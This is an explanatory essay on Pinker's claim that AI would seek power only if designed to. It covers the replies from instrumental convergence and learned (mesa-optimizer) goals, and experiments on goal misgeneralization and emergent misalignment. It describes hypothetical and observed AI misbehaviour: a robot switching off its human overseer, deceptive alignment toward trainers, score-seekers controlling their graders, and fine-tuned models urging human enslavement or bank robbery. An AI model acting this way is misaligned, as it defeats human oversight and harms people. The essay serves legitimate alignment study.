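# Steven Pinker's claim that AI would want power only if designed to, and the reply from learned goals

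## Pinker's argument and Russell's answer, 2015 to 2020

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, argues that an AI would want power over people only if people designed it to. He attributes the human wish to dominate to natural selection rather than intelligence, so he sees no reason for an engineered machine to share it. His critics answer that a machine could seek power without anyone intending it, either because power helps with some other goal or because training leaves the machine with goals that nobody chose.

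Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable settings. Engineers choose a score, called the training objective, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the settings to improve that score, so nobody sets them by hand. It calculates whether slightly increasing each setting would make the score better or worse, moves all the settings a little in the better direction, and repeats, often many times. It is called "descent" because the score is customarily written as an error that should shrink. If θ stands for the settings, L for the error and η for a small step size, each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error at the current settings. For example, with a single setting w, an error of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the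 slope at w = 0 is −6, so one round moves w to 0.6. The next moves it to 1.08, and later rounds approach 3.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal, as when a courier wants a full tank in order to make deliveries. A dominance drive is a desire for power over others for its own sake, which many social animals have.

### The argument from natural selection

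Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, made the case in an essay for the website Edge, and his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) filled it in. The magazine adaptation of the book's passage is Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Together the two texts give this argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of reaching a goal.
2. That ability does not settle what the goal is. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something."
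3. In humans, intelligence comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection, which produced the whole bundle, is a competition.
4. A system that engineers design has not gone through that competition, so it need not have those goals.

The 2018 text illustrates the conclusion with the shmoos, blobby creatures from Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*. They use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat rather than to conquer anyone.

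Pinker also tried to explain why people think otherwise. In 2015 he wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This criticism may be fair to some of the prophets, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

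The least disputed step in Pinker's argument is that goals are separate from intelligence. He traces this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that reasoning finds the means to ends that come from somewhere else. Writers on AI risk call it the orthogonality thesis, a name they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, welcomed Pinker's agreement on this point in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a reply that followed an earlier Edge comment in which he made his argument. The thesis alone supports neither side, since it implies that intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness. Pinker does think reason can lead to decency when an agent's interests depend on how others treat it, because the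 agent cannot persuade them that only its own interests count. But this does not apply to an agent strong enough to do without anyone's cooperation.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The four steps establish the weak claim that a designed system *could* lack a dominance drive. The strong claim, which is the one that would let people stop worrying, is that a designed system will have the drive *only if* engineers put it in.

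Pinker moves between the weak and strong claims. His 2015 remark that despots are "not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems" needs only the weak claim. So does his 2018 line that a designed system "could just as easily think like shmoos", although "just as easily" suggests a probability that his argument doesn't support. He made the strong claim in an undated video interview with Big Think. "Unless we program it with a goal of subjugating less intelligent beings", he said, there is no reason to think a machine will go that way.

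Pinker came close to the claim in a 2020 podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published in transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits...* (2020). He said that natural selection made winning the goal of its products, but that for an artifact we design "there's just no reason that would be true". Taken strictly, this means that no reason exists, so anyone who can give one has answered it.

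The strong claim follows from the weak one only with the further premise that goals enter a system solely through natural selection or someone's deliberate choice, which the essays leave unstated. That premise fails if a system can derive new goals from the ones it already has, or if training can instil a goal that no one chose.

AI researchers have made arguments similar to Pinker's. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argues that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Zador and LeCun reason that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear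 dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, which suggests that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

This is decent evidence for the weak claim, as is Pinker's favourite example in the Big Think interview, the existence of women. Neither example is enough to establish the strong claim, because women and elephants are products of natural selection too. They show that selection can produce intelligence without much desire for power, but they don't show what engineering would produce.

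### The instrumental reply

Omohundro (2008) published an answer to the strong claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, well before any of these texts appeared. He argued that giving a machine harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless. Any sufficiently advanced system that pursues goals will tend to improve itself, protect itself from damage and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", an unfortunate word here because they are instrumental goals and do not require a love of power. He says they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the Big Think interview, Pinker assumes the opposite default, that an AI will have no urge to subjugate unless someone programs it in. Much of the later exchange is about which default is right.

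MIRI replied to Pinker in 2014. It agreed that fear of megalomaniac machines is anthropomorphism, but it worried about a machine whose only goal is, for example, to calculate digits of pi. Such a machine would best achieve this goal by turning all available resources into computers and removing anything that might interrupt the calculation, including people.

Russell gave a simpler example in a Facebook argument about the Zador and LeCun article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions with uncertain results. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If q is the robot's chance of success when nobody interferes, and p is the chance that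 the human switches it off first, then a robot that leaves the human alone succeeds with probability q(1 − p), and one that presses the button succeeds with probability q. If pressing carries no penalty, it is the better choice for any p above zero, even for a robot with no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. The model can include this risk. If r is the chance that retaliation stops the delivery, pressing now succeeds with probability q(1 − r), so it is the better choice only when r is smaller than p. For a weak robot among alert humans, r is large, and Zador is right about that robot. But this protection comes from the balance of power, and it shrinks as the machine grows more capable. Zador also pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field round its off switch and hurt nobody. Russell answered that a machine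 nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

LeCun replied that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to stay switched on. This is correct, and it covers many bounded errands, but it doesn't cover the time before delivery or a goal with no end point, such as making money. He also wrote that engineers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of the objective, and compared the worry to a worry about cars without brakes. That is an odd comparison for his side, since engineers add brakes because a car without them is dangerous by default, and Omohundro holds the same view of AI without safeguards. Yet later in the same thread LeCun asserted the strong claim: "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

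Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated the debate, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can manage the gap between the objectives they write and the values they hold. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of managing it, but Russell would not.

### The debate of June 2020

By the time he met Russell on the podcast, Pinker knew the instrumental argument and raised it himself. Its proponents say that a system with any goal must preserve itself, since it cannot reach the goal if it does not exist. Pinker called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does not resist when he drops it into a toilet or lets the battery run down, and a bee dies when it stings because its programming serves the colony rather than the bee.

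Pinker's iPhone example shows that not all complex systems work for their own survival, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, which concerns systems that choose actions by how well each serves a goal. A phone doesn't choose actions that way. Pinker then made a better point, that nobody would buy a phone that whined and disobeyed as its battery ran low. Customers and engineers do filter out behaviour that annoys them, at least when they can see it.

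The bee fits Russell's view. On the instrumental account, survival matters only insofar as it serves the goal, so an agent should give up its life when doing so serves the goal better, as the bee does. A machine that behaved like a bee would let itself be destroyed for its task, but it would also attack anyone who threatened the task.

Pinker then turned to stories of collateral damage, in which a machine pursues one goal and ruins everything else, such as a paperclip maker that converts human bodies into paperclips or a cancer researcher that induces tumours in the whole population. He called these stories self-refuting, arguing that nobody designs even a car around a single goal, since it has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. He quoted Russell's own remark that engineers just call it building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down.

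Russell replied that the paperclip story is a thought experiment about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people set an objective and the machine optimises it. He said a very powerful machine with the wrong objective would be a menace. Pinker agreed, but said that a super-optimiser pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

Pinker's position is somewhat inconsistent here. He defined intelligence as skill at reaching goals and insisted that the goals themselves are separate from it. By that definition, a machine that is superb at making paperclips is intelligent, whatever the merit of its goal. Calling it stupid because of that goal makes the goal part of the definition again, which was Russell's complaint. The 2018 text has the same problem. It says that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, which seems right, but a machine could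 fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else.

Russell had the stronger argument about the number of goals. He said that a thousand goals still add up to one ability to rank futures. Suppose a delivery system gives speed a weight of 0.7 and fuel a weight of 0.3. It scores each possible future on both, adds the weighted scores, and picks the future with the highest total. A third goal would change the ranking but not the procedure. The danger lies in whatever the list of goals omits. Russell said that nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that an optimiser will typically push the omitted quantities to extreme values, because that lets it do better on the listed ones. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that extremes look attractive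 only to a system that knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty might well weaken the effect, but the omitted goal would still be missing from the list.

Russell then addressed the dominance drive directly for the first time. He said that the problem of control does not come from a will to dominance, and that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed it did. He cited Omohundro's argument that a super-optimiser given any finite list of goals will try to gain computing power and other resources that help it achieve them. So even if Pinker's natural-selection argument is sound, it does not address Russell's concern. Calling it a straw man is a bit harsh, since Pinker had separately set out the collateral-damage worry and tried to answer it. Russell had also just compared humans facing AI with chimpanzees facing humans and with the Iraqi army facing the American one.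 Pinker reasonably objected that such comparisons assume the competition they are supposed to predict.

Pinker fell back on testing, saying that engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before they give it control of anything. A year earlier, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he had supported this with historical evidence that rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. That progress depended on accidents being small enough to learn from.

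Russell doubted that testing would suffice. Intel had tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry. He also recalled LeCun telling him that only an extremely stupid person would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about Facebook's maximising of clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. Both sides can use the story, since a large company did deploy a bad objective to an enormous public, but people then noticed and replaced it, as Pinker expects them to.

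Pinker and Russell were closer in practice than one might think from their argument. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker allowed that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. His most promising reply, which he hardly developed, was that engineers could build tools for specific problems instead of machines that rank whole futures and pursue the best one by any means. Russell's point about rankings does not apply to a tool that does not rank futures. Russell also wanted to abandon the standard model, though in favour of machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

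In all of Russell's examples, people write down an objective that leaves something out, and the machine pursues what they wrote. His remedy is for that mistake. Pinker assumed that a designed system has the goals of its design. Neither man discussed the possibility that a goal could form inside a system during training and differ from the objective its engineers chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had raised this possibility a year before their conversation, but neither mentioned the paper. They did discuss deep learning at length, mostly agreeing on its limits. The question may not have come up because both expected powerful AI to need something more than trained networks.

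LeCun had come nearer to this point in the Facebook thread, almost in passing. He wrote that the systems of the time optimised their objective during training and then carried out the task without regard to it. He found this reassuring, because such a system had no way to depart spontaneously from its original behaviour. But it also means that once the system is running, the settings left by training determine what it does, rather than the engineers' objective.

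## How training could produce goals nobody designed: the 2019 paper

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a general theory of how training could leave a system with goals that its engineers never chose. The paper was not a reply to Pinker, whose name does not appear in its text or its 35 references. Other people later used the theory to challenge his argument, because it bears on his unstated premise that a goal must come either from natural selection or from somebody's decision.

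### Purposes and goals

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would. Hubinger and colleagues say that the designer optimised the cap for holding water, but the cap itself doesn't search for or optimise anything, so it has a purpose but no goal. They say much the same of networks that classify images. Gradient descent tunes such a network to make few errors, but the network generally doesn't compare possible answers by how many errors each would cause.

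"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Route planners are optimisers, and so is gradient descent, which searches through a network's possible settings. A trained network would be one too if gradient descent happened to find settings that make the network predict the results of various plans and pick the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the process that produced it. The term refers to the whole network and doesn't imply that there is a separate agent inside it.

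This definition is about internal workings, so behaviour alone can't show whether a network meets it. Any object can be described as maximising something. A bottle cap, for example, could be said to maximise how well it behaves like a bottle cap. Under the definition, such a description isn't enough to make something an optimiser. This helps answer Pinker, who suspects his opponents of reading human desires into machines. But relying on internal workings also makes the theory hard to test, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" admits to having no general and precise definition of an optimiser to check a network against.

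A mesa-optimizer chooses between plans using its own objective, the learned goal. Nobody writes this goal down; gradient descent produces it because pursuing it led to good scores in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned goal match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what people want. Russell's coffee robot and his orange sky are failures of outer alignment, because the objectives people wrote down left something out. Inner alignment could fail even if the engineers had written down exactly what they wanted.

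Hubinger and colleagues are worried by the same observation about trained systems that reassured LeCun. Once training stops, a mesa-optimizer acts on its learned goal rather than the training objective, including in situations that training never covered.

### Why training might produce a planner

Engineers could end up with a planner they didn't ask for if planning is a good way to score well. Planning isn't needed in noughts and crosses, because a few fixed rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 relied on a search procedure that engineers wrote by hand. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network without one would have to develop something like a search of its own to play chess well.

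They argue more generally that diverse tasks favour search, and they sketch the reason in a toy model. Suppose a system will meet N different situations, each of which calls for a completely different way of acting. Training has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate ways of acting. Part of this power can go into building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Building that ability costs f(x) bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into ready-made responses, and since these must cover all N situations, each situation gets only its share. The best amount of inner search is

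x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x],

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the bracket largest, and f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper gives no values for P or f. For illustration only, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². The bracket is then largest at x = N/2, up to x = 10, where the search ability uses up the whole budget.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Power per situation with inner search | Power per situation without it |
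|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Inner search is hardly worth having when a system faces only two situations, but with twenty, it is best to put all the training effort into it. As the situations multiply, each ready-made response gets a smaller share of that effort, while the system can still direct all its own searching at the situation it currently faces.

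The result depends a good deal on f. Suppose a search procedure does nothing until training has used 90 bits on it, so that f(x) is 90 + x² for any x above zero. The budget then allows at most about 3.2 bits of search. Ready-made responses do better at N = 10 and N = 20, and search does better only with 32 or more situations. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this difficulty as "reachability". Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partly built planner may be no better than none. They acknowledge that the toy model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

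The paper's other main reason is compression. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a planner can be a short way of encoding a complicated policy. For a long, winding maze, a list of every turn would be long, whereas a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. So a training process with a strong enough bias towards short solutions might produce a system that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

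The same reasoning suggests that engineers could make planners less likely by penalising the time a network spends computing, by supplying a search procedure by hand so that the network has less need to learn its own, or by keeping each system's tasks narrow. The paper mentions a proposal to get the abilities of a general intelligence from many separate services, which is close to the tools for specific problems that Pinker suggested to Russell in 2020. The theory therefore gives Pinker's suggestion some support, but it is less reassuring about the general-purpose models that the leading companies have built.

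### Why the learned goal can be the wrong one

Gradient descent scores what a network does and has no access to why the network does it. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ again stands for the network's settings, π_θ is the policy, or way of acting, that those settings produce, and E is an average over the situations in training. O_base is the training objective and O_mesa is the learned goal. In the first line, training picks the settings whose policy scores best on the training objective. In the second, the network picks the policy that best serves its learned goal, on the simplifying assumption that it does this perfectly. The learned goal doesn't appear in the first line, so training can influence it only through the behaviour it leads to. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training,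 the score cannot favour one over the other.

The paper's example is a maze in which every door is red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so a network with the goal of reaching doors and a network with the goal of reaching red things would earn identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the trained network may go to a door, fail to find its way anywhere, or navigate skillfully to the red objects. Researchers call the last outcome goal misgeneralization, because the network is still competent in the new maze but uses that competence for a goal other than the intended one.

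An engineer who anticipated the problem could paint some of the training doors blue. That would settle the question of redness, but any finite set of mazes is compatible with many goals, so the engineer would have to think of every other difference that might matter. Training can also fail to separate two goals even when the system has enough information to tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that lights a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward whenever the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. Yet a system that wants to press the button and a system that wants light will both press as often as they can, so training will not select one over the other.

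Many wrong goals would be proxy goals, which served the training objective during training but can stop serving it later. A cleaning robot might have the goal of sweeping dusty floors, which keeps the floor clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Or it might have the goal of filling its vacuum cleaner with dust, and later start vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

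Proxies have an advantage in training because they take less computation. A system that pursues the training objective itself must keep working out how each action affects that objective. With a good proxy, training has already done much of this work, which leaves the system more computing time for planning. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A real child dislikes pain, so it can reach the same conclusion much faster.

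More training might fix the problem. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a system would often become good at pursuing proxies first and might then move closer to the training objective, particularly if engineers keep finding situations where the two conflict. But they fear deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal understands the training objective and pursues it only while doing otherwise would get the system modified.

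### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection is the paper's one real example of an optimising process that produced an optimiser with different goals. To a first approximation, selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes. It produced human brains, which make plans, but people don't plan around the number of copies of their genes. They want food, resources, community and mates, which were correlated with reproduction among their ancestors. They may also decide to have no children.

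Pinker had made the same point more than twenty years earlier. In his book *How the Mind Works* (1997), he wrote that natural selection's ultimate goal is to propagate genes, but that it doesn't follow that this is people's ultimate goal. He argued this at length in *Against Nature*, an essay for Discover magazine, where he called the theory that the brain maximises genetic fitness "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", citing contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy. Genes build brains that enjoy health, sex, friends and children, and these enjoyments tended to spread the genes in the environment where humans evolved. Then the environment changed. A taste for sugar served foragers well because they could hardly get too much of it, but it serves people badly now that sugar is plentiful. Pinker was describing a proxy goal that no longer matches what selection favoured, though he didn't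 use that term.

So Pinker can't very well deny that an optimising process may produce goals other than the one it selects for, but he can object that training is unlike natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues give him some support, calling the comparison "an evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts each of a network's weights, the settings that determine its behaviour. The need to fit instructions for a brain into DNA favoured compact designs, which may have favoured planners, and deep learning lacks that particular pressure. Early humans also couldn't have learned that genes existed from anything they saw or heard, so to care about genes they would have needed a model of DNA from birth. An AI system, by contrast, may learn a good deal about its training objective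 from its data. Both differences suggest that the human case overstates the risk for machines, and later critics have put much more weight on such differences.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" claims less for the comparison with evolution than people sometimes attribute to it. The paper uses the comparison to explain its concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such a mismatch can occur. Its red-door maze example doesn't rely on evolution.

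"Risks from Learned Optimization" is cautious about the rest of its theory too. It describes the work as "still only speculative", expresses certainty that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and leaves open whether later ones would. It also leaves open whether a system needs inner search to pursue a coherent goal, and whether inner search is enough. A network might therefore acquire consistent, undesigned aims without meeting the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer. The case against Pinker's premise needs only the more modest point that training selects behaviour and can fail to determine the goal behind it.

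### From an undesigned goal to a wish for power

The theory undermines Pinker's choice between "evolved" and "designed", because a trained network has not been through natural selection and nobody has written its goals. Engineers do choose the network's objective, data and structure, and one could call that design. But in that sense they also "designed" the maze-runner to chase red objects, so design of that kind does not guarantee that the result is what anyone intended.

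Pinker's claim depends heavily on the kind of machine he had in mind, as an early version of it shows. In *How the Mind Works*, he wrote that malevolence "does not come free with computation". He thought somebody has to program it in, as with sight, coordinated movement and common sense. His example was a desktop computer running the word processor WordPerfect, which would go on filling paragraphs and never mutate into depravity. He was right about WordPerfect, since programmers wrote its instructions. But engineers had little success programming vision by hand and got much further by training networks on large collections of pictures. So a capacity that Pinker compared to malevolence can get into a machine without anyone programming it in. Still, the networks learned to see because training rewarded it, and a defender of Pinker can fairly ask what in training would reward malevolence.

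The 2019 paper doesn't answer that question. Its examples of wrong goals include red objects, dusty floors, full vacuum cleaners and pressed buttons, and none of them is a wish for power. Someone could accept the whole paper and still agree with Pinker that no machine will want power for its own sake unless somebody designs it to. Getting from an undesigned goal to the pursuit of power takes a further step, and there are three plausible candidates for it.

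Power could be an instrumental goal. Omohundro's argument that resources and self-protection help with almost any goal applies equally to a goal that training produced by accident. In 1997 Pinker asked what a computer would hope to gain from turning on people: "More floppy disks?" Omohundro's argument implies that it could gain roughly that, since storage is a resource. But this holds only if the system plans and has a goal broad enough for power to be useful. Controlling a government would not help the red-seeking maze-runner, for example. Hubinger and colleagues therefore worry most about systems whose goals and planning carry over to the real world.

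A system trained to want high scores might not want power for its own sake, yet it could still gain from controlling whoever assigns the scores. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that training may favour this motive over a hidden long-term goal that leads a system to score well only as a means. A system with a hidden goal has to reason about when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning might disappear if it is of no use during training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) sets out ways in which motives like wanting high scores might lead to humans losing control, and describes its own analysis as speculative.

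Power could also be a proxy goal. If gaining territory, money or access to other systems raises the score across many training tasks, training might instil a taste for these things that persists where they no longer serve any purpose. This would be a real dominance drive, and it would arise much as Pinker thinks the human one did. Pinker writes that, before effective contraception, people could convert status and wealth into more and healthier children. On that account, the human love of status is itself a proxy goal, which selection instilled because status helped people reproduce. Whether an AI system acquires such a drive would then depend on whether gaining power raises its score in training. It might in a long run of strategy games or simulated businesses, but it presumably doesn't when the task is answering questions about cookery. Engineers can also penalise power-grabbing when they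 notice it.

Finally, a system could absorb the motive from people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to predict what people do only by running something like human judgment inside itself, motives included. They offer this as a reason why a network might become a planner and don't discuss dominance there. But human writing comes from minds that, in Pinker's view, natural selection has equipped with rivalry and ambition, so a network trained on that writing could pick up those motives without going through natural selection itself. The argument is weakest where it moves from modelling a motive to having it. A novelist can understand what a tyrant wants without wanting it too. Human writing is also full of kindness and restraint, which a network could absorb in the same way.

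## What experiments on trained systems have found, 2021 to 2026

### Wrong goals in simple games

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrated its theory with imagined mazes and cleaning robots. Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported a real example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play a video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

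The reward was correct throughout, but it didn't distinguish getting the coin from going right, just as the score in the red-door maze didn't distinguish doors from red things. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained network's skill at staying alive, since it ran straight past coins that it didn't happen to hit.

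The network's exact goal is harder to identify. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the network kept going through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing at the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong targets, so describing the system as having a single learned goal is a simplification even here.

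When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to learn to find coins anywhere. These results give some support to Pinker's view that engineers will fix such faults, although the engineers have to know which feature to vary.

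Two percent isn't always enough, however. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the right goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour. In one game, a mouse should find the cheese, which is usually in the corner. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the games until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third game, 1% was enough.

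Levels that separate the two goals may fail to correct a network if they are rare. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the levels separates the two goals. A network that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If one level in a hundred separates the goals, that is a loss of at most 0.01. If training can end with any average score within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive.

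Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used a second program to look for levels where the network fell furthest short of the best achievable score, and trained on those more often. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In practice, it usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer than ordinary training could handle. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that they tried, but it needed the best achievable score on each level. A version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. The method also requires engineers to create distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which is easier in a game about finding cheese than for a system that runs a company.

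A network that runs to the right might barely count as having a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether preferences that nobody designed are consistent with one another. They trained 108 networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards they offered each network pairs of objects, 276 in all, and recorded which object in each pair it went to.

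Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each network and supposed that the network picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). A lead of one point would mean picking A about 73% of the time. No set of scores would fit a network with circular preferences, such as crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Scores that they fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never rewarded a choice between the objects in those pairs. Preferences from the first round also tended to persist through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward.

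These are toy networks with a single design, and they largely preferred whatever resembled their training objects, so "goal" may be too strong a word. Brown and Young could also predict a network's preferences fairly well from its training history. A goal that nobody designed can still be predictable, and engineers could make use of that.

None of this involves power, but another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes a little closer. In this maze game, the network earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue a resource past the point where the resource helped, as a system with a proxy goal of gaining money or territory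 would. But the experiment can't show whether a large system would learn such a goal.

### A network that learned to plan

Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their networks may have followed simple rules without comparing any plans. To find out whether training can produce a planner, researchers have to look inside the network, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

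One study examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Planning ahead helps because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in game simulator or search procedure. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested planning but could have had some other cause.

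Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, very simple classifiers with 160 adjustable numbers each, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network was evidently computing the information itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one.

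The researchers then altered the plans. They made levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to its internal activity along the short route, and the pattern for the first move of the long route. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they changed. When they changed the planned route of a box instead of the player's, the figure was 56 to 81%. Adding random patterns of similar strength worked in 4 to 34% of cases. This is hard to explain unless the network was using the plans to decide what to do.

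The main objection is that the network's structure made planning easy to learn. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it runs its computation three times before every move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a more ordinary type and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. As far as anyone could tell, the Sokoban network planned for the goal its engineers had rewarded. The CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal but was not shown to plan. Neither experiment demonstrated the mesa-optimizer that worried Hubinger and colleagues, which would plan in pursuit of a wrong goal.

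For language models, the evidence that Bush and colleagues knew of in April 2025 was mostly behavioural. They compare their Sokoban network with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct mistakes in its written reasoning. A model that writes out a plan, finds a fault and tries another is searching in a fairly ordinary sense. But the written reasoning doesn't establish why the model chooses one plan over another. The reason could be the user's request or some preference left over from training.

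### Bad advice and villains

Language models are a better place to look for an answer to Pinker's question about power, because they learn from the writing of people, who often want it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It also advocated enslaving humans, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026).

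In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although it gave the model only a numerical reward for wrong answers and no examples to copy.

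Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation using a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They found one they call the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the normal GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the malicious versions behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text. When engineers then reward bad advice, the model can easily fit the new examples by becoming more like a character who would give bad advice, and that character has other vices too. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some models' written reasoning.

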